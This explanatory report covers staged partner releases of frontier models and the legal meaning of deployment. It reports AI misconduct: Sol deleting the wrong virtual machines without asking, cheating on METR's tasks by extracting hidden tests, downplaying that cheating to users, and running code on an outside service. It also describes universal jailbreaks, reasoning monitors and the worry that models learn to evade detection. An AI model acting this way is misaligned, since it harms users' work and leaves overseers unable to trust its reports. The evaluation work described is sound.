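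The main dispute is therefore about procedure, and the defence of that procedure is weak. Kessler told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the directive and did not need to. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary export licence applications, and they might have asked how Anthropic was supposed to tell foreigners from Americans by the same evening. Limiting the letter to the suspected partners, or giving Anthropic a few days to repair the safeguards, might have dealt with the danger without taking Mythos 5 from the organisations using it to repair their software.

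Some members of Congress showed unease about this approach. On 18 June, a letter to the department, released by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), warned that the directive could set a precedent for the whole industry. At Kessler's hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy in private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before giving it more money for enforcement. Kessler answered that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

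### Favouritism and missing criteria

If a developer and a government choose partners in private, they could easily favour their friends. The Center for American Progress imagines officials approving early access for the Republican National Committee but not the Democratic National Committee before an election. Just Security expects the largest AI companies to benefit most, because the order directs officials to design the framework with developers and mentions no other group. It quotes a law firm that was already advising companies to approach agencies and position themselves to be selected.

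There is little evidence of such abuse so far. The 26 June list included more than 100 institutions, among them government agencies and major companies, and Anthropic described those it could supply as operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. That matches the order's stated purpose. Critics note that the Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, which makes the June directive look like part of a feud. But Lutnick lifted the restrictions within three weeks, and the government also asked OpenAI, which had no such fight, to limit a release, although this was a request and Anthropic had received an order.

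Without criteria, though, outsiders can't tell whether the list is fair. If a regional hospital asks for a covered model and gets no answer, it can't know whether the reason was a failed security check, the small size of its system or its lack of contacts in Washington. The order describes a joint selection, but in June Lutnick approved the list and could change it alone. Neither method is neutral in the way the staged release board proposed in 2021 would have been.

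The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) identifies a similar problem in the classified test. The NSA helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch its mistakes. The article proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. They already have secure buildings and qualified staff, and they don't depend on AI developers for money. If the test had to fit within the 30 days, an extra assessor would leave the government less time to look for vulnerabilities.

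The federation also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. This would be easier than publishing the test. The government has a good reason to keep the test questions secret, since developers could train their models to do badly on them and so stay below the threshold. That reason doesn't apply to a rule that a partner must, for instance, maintain widely used software or run a water system, and have staff who can make repairs. Officials could publish such a rule and still withhold partners' names where disclosure would help an attacker.

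## GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon: three staged releases

OpenAI opened its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request on 26 June 2026, the same day the Commerce Department let more than 100 US institutions use Mythos 5 again. OpenAI released the models to the public 13 days later. In September it launched GPT-6 Astra, a model much better at hacking, again starting with selected organisations, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon for a restricted group. OpenAI published a system card at each stage of the GPT-5.6 release, so we can compare the two stages. Outside testers clearly led OpenAI to change its safeguards before the public release, but there is no visible sign that the early users did.

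### Whether the government approved the partners

GPT-5.6 consists of three models: Sol, the most capable; Terra, for everyday work; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company showed the government its plans and the models' capabilities before the launch. Officials then asked the company to start with "a small group of trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government".

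Press accounts gave officials a larger role. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the government was approving access customer by customer, and *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* refers to about 20 "government-approved organizations". These accounts and OpenAI's could both be true if OpenAI sent a list and officials could strike names from it. The conflict remains unresolved because OpenAI's wording neither confirms nor rules out such a veto, and the press accounts may all depend on Bloomberg's. A formal veto may have made little practical difference. Two weeks earlier, the Commerce Department's directive had led Anthropic to shut down two models, so OpenAI was unlikely to insist on a partner that officials disliked.

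The number of partners is uncertain too. The Stack attributes the figure of 20 to Bloomberg and links it to access through Amazon's Bedrock platform. OpenAI also offered the models through its own API and its programming tool Codex, so the total may have been higher. ndurner's personal newsletter *GPT 5.6 release* names three individuals among the early users, including the business school professor Ethan Mollick. If that is right, the preview reached commentators as well as companies.

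It is similarly unclear whether the public release needed government approval. Techopedia's *U.S. Government Had to Sign Off Before OpenAI Shipped GPT-5.6* reports that OpenAI had to wait for approval from the Commerce Department, which worked with the White House. OpenAI's account of the release in its 9 July system card doesn't mention an approval.

OpenAI complied but said this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from developers, businesses, defenders and foreign partners who needed them. It agreed because it thought doing so was the surest way to get a wider release within weeks. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI was also working with the administration on a "repeatable process for future model releases".

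OpenAI had a commercial reason to object, but its test results support part of its case. In its internal hacking exercises, Luna did worse than GPT-5.5, which the public could already use. Restricting Luna for 13 days therefore seems to have kept little new hacking ability from attackers, and it denied customers a cheaper model. The case for restricting Sol was stronger, because testers were still finding ways around its safeguards.

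### What partners could test

OpenAI wanted to learn from the preview whether its safeguards limited misuse and whether legitimate users could still do normal work reliably and efficiently. Trusted partners are well placed to answer the second question but not the first, because few of them will try to misuse the model.

OpenAI's safeguards for Sol begin with training the model to refuse forbidden requests. While Sol writes an answer, classifiers check the text and patterns in the model's internal activity. If they detect a possible violation, the system pauses the answer while a larger model reviews the conversation, then either resumes the answer or withholds it. OpenAI also looks for suspicious patterns across an account's conversations.

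Partners would experience these checks as refusals and delays. OpenAI warned that the checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate security work, which can look much like an attack at first. It promised to use feedback from the preview to reduce unnecessary blocks, which partners tend to find quickly.

### The evidence published on the first day

OpenAI published test results with the preview, before the public release. The *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) rated all three models "High" in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry under the Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for severe risks. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

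A model reaches the next level, "Critical", if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. To see whether Sol had reached this level, OpenAI had it search widely used software, including browsers, for several days at a time. Sol found real flaws and built parts of attacks, but it never produced a complete, working attack.

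OpenAI also spent more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips looking for universal jailbreaks, then tested the best one on hacking tasks. With blocking switched off, Sol solved 83.0 per cent of the tasks under the jailbreak, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. With the early safeguards on, the attacker succeeded in 10 per cent of tasks. After OpenAI improved the safeguards, the rate fell to zero. This is good evidence that OpenAI had blocked this jailbreak, but it can't show how many others remained.

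A trial with a few partners can't reliably measure rare faults, so OpenAI estimated how often some of them would occur with a method it calls deployment simulation. It took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5 from users who allowed their data to be used to improve models, removed the last answer from each, and had Sol write a new one. Automatic graders then checked the new answers for violations. For example, OpenAI predicted that about 8.6 in every 100,000 turns would break its harassment policy. When it tested the method on GPT-5.5, whose real rates it knew, the median error was a factor of 1.2.

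The simulation has an advantage over a partner trial because it uses the public's conversations, including those of people no developer would choose as partners. But those conversations were with an older model. Someone who has learned that Sol can carry out longer attacks may ask it for things that nobody bothered to ask GPT-5.5.

Recorded tool replies may not fit a long programming task, so OpenAI had another model imitate the tools, using a copy of the original code. It then asked Sol to tell real sessions from simulated ones. Sol picked the simulated session as the real one 42 per cent of the time, not far below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. OpenAI predicted from the simulations that Sol would rarely do things a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, but would do them more often than GPT-5.5.

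OpenAI saw a similar increase during actual use by its staff. One employee authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers). Sol couldn't find them, ran a destructive clean-up on three others without asking, and later acknowledged that someone's work might be lost.

### Why METR could not score the model

METR (2026) published its own evaluation on the day of the preview. OpenAI had given it the final version of Sol, another version it called "railfree", and access to the model's raw reasoning. METR usually measures a model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR used more than 100 programming tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

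Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In some tasks, its trial submissions contained hidden code that revealed the tests METR would use to grade it. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts.

| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
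|---|---|---|
| As failure | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, relying instead on the general trend in AI progress and on other test scores that OpenAI supplied. The conclusion is plausible but less independent than one based on METR's own measurement would have been.

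OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff also had to approve METR's report. METR said it had not changed its conclusions or tone as a result, and that it had understood the review to cover only confidential information. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on such information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight that the public could depend on.

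METR found the cheating somewhat reassuring because Sol did it openly and OpenAI detected and reported it. METR thought OpenAI would therefore probably also have noticed more serious problems, such as a model systematically seeking power. This argument depends on monitors being able to read the model's reasoning. When told to control its reasoning, Sol succeeded in 1.3 per cent of cases with long reasoning, compared with 0.4 per cent for its predecessor GPT-5.5. That rate is still very low, so the argument seems sound for Sol.

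METR also warned that if a later model misbehaved much less, the reason might be that it had learned to avoid detection. It said a normal evaluation before release could not settle this, because the evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

### What changed before the public release

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) replaced the preview version and added results from the UK AI Security Institute and from four private companies that had tried to defeat the safeguards. The companies began testing on 3 June, more than three weeks before the preview. OpenAI let them see its monitoring model's reasoning and its classifiers' labels, and said it had dealt with all their findings before launch.

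The institute had similar access and also saw the exact wording of OpenAI's policies. It found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing, often within hours. Some let Sol carry out long tasks such as finding flaws and developing exploits, apparently with no loss of ability. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each jailbreak, then the institute tried again. By launch, OpenAI had addressed the specific methods reported to it, but the institute expected more testing to find similar ones.

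This is the most important addition to the July system card. OpenAI wanted its safeguards to be strong enough that an attacker would need "considerable time and effort" to find a universal jailbreak. A few hours is not much time, but the institute's staff are experts and had information that attackers lack. Neither set of tests directly measures how long an attacker without that information would need, which is the crucial question. Partners and the public could not weigh the institute's results during the preview because OpenAI had not published them.

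The institute also tested Sol's hacking ability. Sol completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in 7 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10. With so few attempts, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 7 per cent of the time. Sol didn't finish a second exercise with stronger defences, but it reached step 21 of 23 in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute concluded that Sol could attack at least small business networks with weak defences, once it was inside and someone had told it to attack.

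Irregular, which tested Sol on different tasks, thought it was only equal to GPT-5.5 or slightly better. In the institute's hacking tests, Sol tried to cheat in 12 per cent of samples, compared with 15 per cent for GPT-5.5. METR had warned that the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so one tester's rate may not apply to another's tasks.

In one impossible task, Sol ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert at the institute. OpenAI disclosed this sign of trouble on 9 July, near the end of a very long document. More than two weeks later, the institute began the exercise in which models took 19 unsanctioned actions.

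OpenAI described its approach to the public release as "more conservative". Its safeguards for Sol blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as those of earlier models. That figure doesn't compare the public release with the preview, so it doesn't show how much OpenAI tightened the safeguards in the 13 days. In ChatGPT and Codex, users whose requests the safeguards blocked could easily try a less capable model instead.

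On a set of difficult examples, OpenAI's monitoring system detected nearly the same share of risky cyber cases in the June and July results, 81.6 per cent and then 80.6 per cent. The preview partners may have complained about blocked work, and the option to switch models may have been a response. But OpenAI doesn't attribute any change to the partners in the July card, although it describes in detail how it responded to the professional testers.

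Partners may also have contributed less because cheating can be hard to notice from finished work and a cheerful summary. The institute found that Sol often played down its cheating in messages to the user while calling it cheating in its reasoning. A monitor given only the model's actions was much less reliable than one given its reasoning.

### Which functions OpenAI reserves for vetted users

In the public release, OpenAI reserves some hacking functions for members of Trusted Access for Cyber, which now belongs to a wider security programme called Daybreak. Members can use the model more freely to confirm flaws, analyse malware, build systems that detect attacks, and test patches. Other users can still ask for help debugging code or looking for flaws in it themselves, but OpenAI blocks large-scale automated searches for flaws and the development of multi-step exploits.

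Individuals can apply by verifying their identity, and organisations can apply for their teams. According to IT Brief UK, members will lose access to the most capable models unless they use hardware-backed passkeys, which make it harder to take over an account with a stolen password. OpenAI has said it will restrict access for high-risk organisations and countries.

Claw Times describes three levels of access in May 2026, before GPT-5.6. Ordinary users had GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, verified defenders had the same model with looser safeguards, and defenders of critical infrastructure could use GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to be more permissive. A separate programme offers vetted organisations some of the riskier biology functions.

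OpenAI keeps monitoring members of its programme and still blocks the most dangerous requests. In Anthropic's first arrangement for Mythos Preview, Anthropic monitored its Glasswing partners but blocked nothing automatically. OpenAI's approach may interrupt more of its members' legitimate work, but it relies less on every member being honest and keeping its accounts secure, so OpenAI can safely admit more members.

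### How a Critical rating delayed Astra

With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had to decide whether to slow down for a more dangerous model. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Astra having reached the Critical level. OpenAI had come to that view the night before. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company to evaluate a model and settle its safeguards before deploying it.

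For a Critical model, the safeguards must also cover development. OpenAI has to guard against attackers using the model and against the model taking harmful actions that nobody authorised. Such actions can happen before any customer has access, as in the July break-in at Hugging Face. Astra was not involved, but *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) cited both the break-in and the early results for Astra as reasons to strengthen OpenAI's controls throughout training.

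OpenAI paused some of its training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks. It held back larger training runs for future Astra versions longer, and restarted the largest on 28 August after introducing new security requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical, the first model it had placed at that level. It also judged that the safeguards were now good enough for release. It opened Astra to selected organisations two days later, 27 days after the first warning.

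The evidence for the rating is strong. Astra scored 100 per cent on a benchmark of known flaws in V8, the component that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better than Sol on this test, during which it also found and used two unreported flaws. OpenAI, working with experts, also saw Astra build an attack that took control of a computer when a well-defended browser opened a web page file.

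The evidence for the safeguards is harder to judge. When OpenAI used known jailbreak techniques to ask for forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests and Sol refused 59 per cent. If these rates held for every attempt, an attacker who had to get past a refusal at each of 50 steps would need about 120 attempts with Sol and nearly 590 with Astra, which would give OpenAI's account monitoring far more attempts to detect. But one universal jailbreak would remove this protection at every step, so the institute's success against GPT-5.6 matters more than an average refusal rate.

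OpenAI also tested whether Astra would misbehave without an attacker's help. It gave Sol and Astra the hardest tasks from the exercise that had led to the Hugging Face break-in, and added security systems as bait, which a model could attack instead of solving the task. Sol tried to reach the bait in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. Both models ran without the safeguards that customers' versions have.

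The difference is impressive, but METR warned in June about exactly this kind of improvement. Astra may respect limits better, or it may be better at recognising a trap. OpenAI also modelled the test on an incident it already knew about, and a model that passes could still attack out-of-scope targets in a different situation. Even if Astra had passed 100 such tests, its true failure rate could be almost 3 per cent. The UK AI Security Institute also examined a pre-release version, and its findings deserve more weight on this point than OpenAI's because the institute neither trained nor sells the model.

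OpenAI planned to make Astra generally available soon, but to open its advanced security functions first to a small group of testers and then to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In its 1 September post, it did not say how it had chosen the testers or whether the government had been involved. The omission is notable given the dispute over GPT-5.6 and because the agencies had finished the voluntary framework a month earlier.

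Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that Astra's safeguards might slow or stop ordinary users' legitimate tasks, including work unrelated to security. A person using ChatGPT or Codex may be able to review the action and continue, but in a product that uses Astra through the API, the task stops. Companies that build such products therefore have to plan for interruptions that they did not cause and may not be able to explain to their customers.

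### Gemini 4 Argon and the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and at first gave access only to a restricted group. This was a marked change from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it quickly released to the public. We don't know Google's criteria for choosing the group or how far it has widened access since. Without the criteria, we can't tell whether Google was mainly limiting a danger, managing demand or favouring important customers.

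OpenAI had planned to release another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October but reportedly shelved it after internal tests. It is unclear whether any partners already had access. If none did, OpenAI's staff found the problem before early access began. If some partners were already using the model, OpenAI would have had to withdraw it from those who had begun building on it and check what it had done on their systems.

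### The releases compared

A dash in the table means that the answer is not established.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| First users | About 20 partners, whose names OpenAI shared with the government | Selected organisations; a small group of testers for advanced security work | A restricted group |
| Days to wider access | 13 | – | – |
| Evidence published on the first day | A system card and METR's report; the UK institute's results came 13 days later | OpenAI's main results came two days earlier, with a system card promised for launch | – |
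| Who could delay | OpenAI, and in practice the US government | OpenAI, which delayed parts of development and release | Google |
| What early users' reports demonstrably changed | Nothing that OpenAI attributes to them | – | – |

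## When partner access counts as release in law

OpenAI published a system card for GPT-5.6 on the day its first partners got the models, while Anthropic published one for Mythos Preview after some customers had used it for weeks. Whether a developer may wait until after partners get access now depends partly on legal definitions. Under the European Union's AI Act, most duties begin when a developer places a model "on the market". In California and New York, they begin when it "deploys" one. If a partner trial meets the definition, the developer must produce a safety report when the trial starts. Otherwise it can usually wait until a wider release.

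### What the EU counts as placing on the market

Under the AI Act, a developer places a general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of work) on the market when it first makes the model available in the EU. Making a model available means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity. The law firm Freshfields notes that this includes supplying it for free. The definition sets no minimum number of users and doesn't require applications to be open to the public, so a free preview for one European company could count as placing the model on the market.

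In July 2025, the European Commission, the EU's executive, published its interpretation of what counts as release in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Its examples include supplying a model through an API, through a cloud service or by copying it onto a customer's own computers, which are the usual routes for early access. The Commission's *General FAQ* also counts some internal use, when a company relies on the model for work that is essential to a product or service it provides to others, or that affects the rights of people in the EU. A developer could therefore have legal duties before any partner has the model, although Apollo Research considers the legal position on internal use of general-purpose models uncertain.

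Where a model is supplied matters more than its price. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) points out that every example in the final guidelines concerns the Union market, so supplying a bank in Ohio doesn't trigger the duties. It is less clear whether they apply if the bank's programmers in Frankfurt log in under the American contract. If a US integrator sells its product in Europe, the developer stays responsible for the model, according to PPC Land, unless the developer has explicitly excluded distribution in the EU. If it has, the guidelines treat the integrator as the model's provider, who takes on the duties.

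The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model reaches the market. This exemption clearly covers a developer that sends a snapshot to an external evaluator. It is harder to apply to partners because the reasoning is circular. Testing is exempt until the model is on the market, and the model is on the market once the developer supplies it for more than testing. CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* suggests that Anthropic could probably rely on the exemption for Project Glasswing. It adds that the exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, but says Glasswing was probably not that kind of testing.

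That reading seems generous, because Glasswing's partners were using the model to test their own software, and what Anthropic learned about the model was a by-product. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* also notes that the EU's guidance suggests staged access and vetted use as ways to reduce a model's risks. If limiting access to vetted users kept a model off the market, developers would have little need for such guidance.

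### The duties that follow in Europe

Once a model is on the EU market, its developer must document it for regulators, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. It must also give companies that build AI systems with the model enough information to understand what it can and can't do, and keep that information up to date. This last duty doesn't cover clients that only use the model in their own work, and preview contracts include no similar commitment. CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) adds that a developer from outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative there.

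Developers of the most capable models have further duties. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it, and the Commission can designate others. CMS sees little doubt that Mythos qualifies. The developer must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. It must also notify the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, without delay. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover.

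Under the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed, a signatory must assess a model's systemic risks and judge them acceptable before placing the model on the EU market. It must also send the AI Office a report on the model by the day it does so, although the office may accept an interim report and wait up to 15 business days for the full one. The code's deadline of two weeks before market placement applies to the developer's general safety framework, although CMS applies it to the whole assessment. Because the model report goes to the AI Office, a partner with early access may never see it.

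### What the Commission said about Mythos Preview

On 17 April, ten days after Anthropic opened Glasswing, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that Anthropic's cybersecurity models were not yet available in the EU. According to RTÉ's *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says*, he also said that under the Code of Practice, Anthropic had to assess and mitigate risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe".

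That goes further than the Act's definition of placing on the market. It makes more sense as a statement about the code, because Anthropic had signed the code and the guidelines describe risk assessment as continuing throughout a model's life. On this reading, Anthropic had to consider the dangers of Mythos before any European customer got it but did not yet owe a model report. Laura Caroli, a researcher who helped draft the Act, gave a simpler explanation of why the EU had so little say. She said Anthropic had not released the model on the market and would face binding obligations if it did, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*.

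The Commission then spent several weeks gathering information. On 4 May the economic commissioner, Valdis Dombrovskis, said that Anthropic had briefed officials and that they were assessing what Mythos meant under EU law, according to Reuters' *European Commission is in contact with Anthropic on Mythos, Dombrovskis says* (2026). Three days later Regnier insisted that access was not the issue, saying that the EU had laws for responding to such risks and that Anthropic owed the Commission guarantees. The news agency Report's *ЕК усиливает давление на Anthropic из-за отсутствия доступа к ИИ Mythos* (2026) added that from August the AI Office would be able to demand access to such models.

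Schaefer (2026) reported in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* that the Commission had nevertheless tried for weeks to get access to Mythos and had met Anthropic four or five times. It had not used its power to designate the model as a systemic risk. Meanwhile, OpenAI had offered the AI Office its GPT-5.5-Cyber model.

None of these statements settled whether Glasswing had put Mythos Preview on the EU market. In April there was a fairly strong argument that it had not, because the named partners were American, although some of them employ many programmers in Europe. That argument became weaker in June, when Anthropic admitted organisations from more than fifteen countries. If even one European company used the model in its business, that would probably have been enough to put it on the EU market. The question mattered much less for Mythos 5 once Anthropic sold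 Fable 5, a version of the same model, in Europe.

European officials eventually negotiated access. A Commission spokesperson told Il Sole 24 Ore that the prospect of access resulted from "strong bilateral cooperation". ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly joined Glasswing in June, but Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) reports that the agency received Mythos 5 only in September. The delay illustrates a weakness in legal duties that depend on supplying a model in Europe. A developer can avoid most of them by keeping the model out of Europe, but an American user can still use it on European systems. CMS considers whether the Act might apply because someone uses a system's output in the EU, and finds the answer unclear.

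### What California and New York count as deployment

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines deploying a frontier model as making it available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The definition excludes access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". Other access can count as deployment whether or not it is commercial, and regardless of the price, the number of users, their location or a label such as "preview" or "experimental".

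A frontier model is trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, including those used in later fine-tuning. This threshold is ten times the EU's figure for systemic risk. Before or when it deploys such a model, the developer must publish a transparency report with the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how much outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as the report. The developer may redact details to protect trade secrets or security, but must describe and justify the redactions.

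At least for models above the threshold, these rules would prevent a repeat of Google's late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI's same-day system card for GPT-5.6 fits the law well.

Anthropic's record with Mythos Preview is harder to judge, because partners had the model for weeks before the system card appeared. Assuming Mythos passed the computing threshold, which is likely, the card was late if those partners were mainly repairing their own software, but on time if they were mainly evaluating the model, as Anthropic implied when it said that customers were "testing" it.

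A developer must report again when it deploys a "substantially modified" version of a model. This matters for early access because partners often start with a snapshot that the developer later changes. But the developer's own safety framework sets the criteria for a substantial change, so each company largely controls which updates it must report.

Some duties apply before any deployment. Every three months, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. It must also report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, but theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. The outsiders who used Mythos through a contractor's systems are not known to have obtained the weights or hurt anyone, so Anthropic probably had no duty to report the incident under SB 53.

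New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the current version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Legislature's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's definition of "deploy" word for word, including the exclusion. The transparency report requirements are also identical, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. But New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state.

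New York is stricter in other ways. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. To operate a frontier model in the state, a large developer must file a disclosure statement that names its main owners and contacts. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. Neither state puts these duties on ordinary partners. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that a company that only uses, hosts or builds on another company's model is not a frontier developer.

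In both states, a developer must publish what it knows when a partner trial counts as deployment, but nobody has to approve the trial. CMS observes that California doesn't prohibit releasing a model with catastrophic risks. The EU's code is formally stricter because a developer that signs it must first judge the risk acceptable, but the developer makes that judgment itself.

### How the developers' own frameworks treat partners

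California and New York both require large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, so a company's definition of deployment can have legal force. Breaking the framework can lead to a fine, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation in California. They found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to important commitments in most of the 2025 frameworks. Anthropic's framework scored highest of the twelve, at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. Vaguer commitments make it harder for a state to prove that a company broke them.

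OpenAI comes closest to treating partner access as deployment. The April 2025 edition of its Preparedness Framework requires the company to test every frontier model for dangerous capabilities before deploying it externally. If a model reaches the High level, OpenAI must also show that its safeguards are sufficient. It followed this order with GPT-6 Astra.

Google DeepMind's threshold was later, at general availability. The February 2025 edition of its Frontier Safety Framework required a governance body to approve a safety case, a reasoned argument that the risk is acceptable, before a model with certain dangerous capabilities reached that point. Google could therefore give partners access to a model, or even offer the public an "experimental" version, before that approval was due. This helps explain why Google and the British parliamentarians disagreed about when Google had deployed Gemini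 2.5 Pro.

Anthropic's 2025 policy treated access for trusted users as a special case of deployment. The company could give them a version with fewer safeguards if other controls provided equivalent protection. It handled Mythos Preview less consistently, publishing a full system card when it announced Glasswing, as if the programme were a deployment, but not when pilot users got earlier versions.

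### Three kinds of access compared

The table applies each definition to a new model that is large enough to fall under all three laws and is not yet on sale anywhere. "Yes" means the access counts as placing on the market or deployment. The last three rows are based on both the wording of the 2025 frameworks and what the companies have done.

| | Snapshot sent to an external evaluator | Free trial for a US bank's product team | Paid access for vetted firms, some in the EU |
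|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No | No, but unclear if the bank's staff in the EU use the model | Yes, once an EU firm has access; unclear if the developer presents it as testing |
| California SB 53 | No | Unclear: depends on the primary purpose | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act | No | Unclear, as in California | Yes, if the model has a link to New York |
| OpenAI's framework | No | Probably | Yes |
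| Anthropic's framework | No | Unclear | Yes |
| Google's framework | No | Probably not | Unclear |

Access for evaluators is easy to classify because the laws exempt it. They do so sensibly, since a developer that had to publish a full report before any outside testing would have much less to put in it. Paid access is also fairly easy to classify, because a company that pays to use a model in its business is rarely using it mainly to evaluate it. Trials like the bank's are the hardest to classify, and they are among the most common forms of early access.

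### How a developer can stretch "primary purpose"

Suppose a developer gives 50 companies free access to a new model for eight weeks. The contract calls this an evaluation, and each company fills in a questionnaire at the end. But the companies use the model almost entirely for ordinary work, and most of them start paying for it in the ninth week. The developer could argue that the primary purpose was evaluation because it charged nothing and collected feedback. A regulator could answer that the companies used the model for two months and spent only an hour on the questionnaire.

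The statutes don't settle whose purpose counts. Their wording concerns the developer's act of making the model available, which suggests that the developer's purpose counts, and the developer also writes the contract that records it. The meaning of "evaluating" is also unsettled. Both laws are about catastrophic risk, so the exclusion more naturally covers people who measure what the model can do and how it might fail than a bank that tries a model to decide whether to buy it, although the bank is evaluating it in the everyday sense. If every trial before a purchase counted as evaluation, a developer could supply hundreds of companies without publishing anything.

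A developer might also add a few university groups to the 50 companies and describe the whole programme as research. A regulator could reasonably reply that the exclusion covers making a model available to "a third party", which favours judging each partner's access separately. The exclusion would then cover the university groups but not most of the companies.

Preview terms like Google Cloud's, which allow only testing, help a developer claim that it has not deployed the model. The looser terms of OpenAI and Anthropic make that claim hard to believe. How partners use the model is better evidence than the "preview" label. A regulator could ask whether the developer gave partners a test plan, whether they could use the results in their own business, and whether access ended when the tests did. By those criteria, Glasswing was a deployment from the start, because partners used the model to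 repair their own software and were to pay for it once their credits ran out.

Developers can object that a strict reading would force them to publish results about a model that will soon change, or discourage them from running trials at all. But they can update a report later, as OpenAI did when it had more results and replaced its first GPT-5.6 system card. The laws also allow redactions and don't require a long document. If a developer finds even a short report too much work before a trial with 50 companies, it may not have tested the model enough to start the trial.
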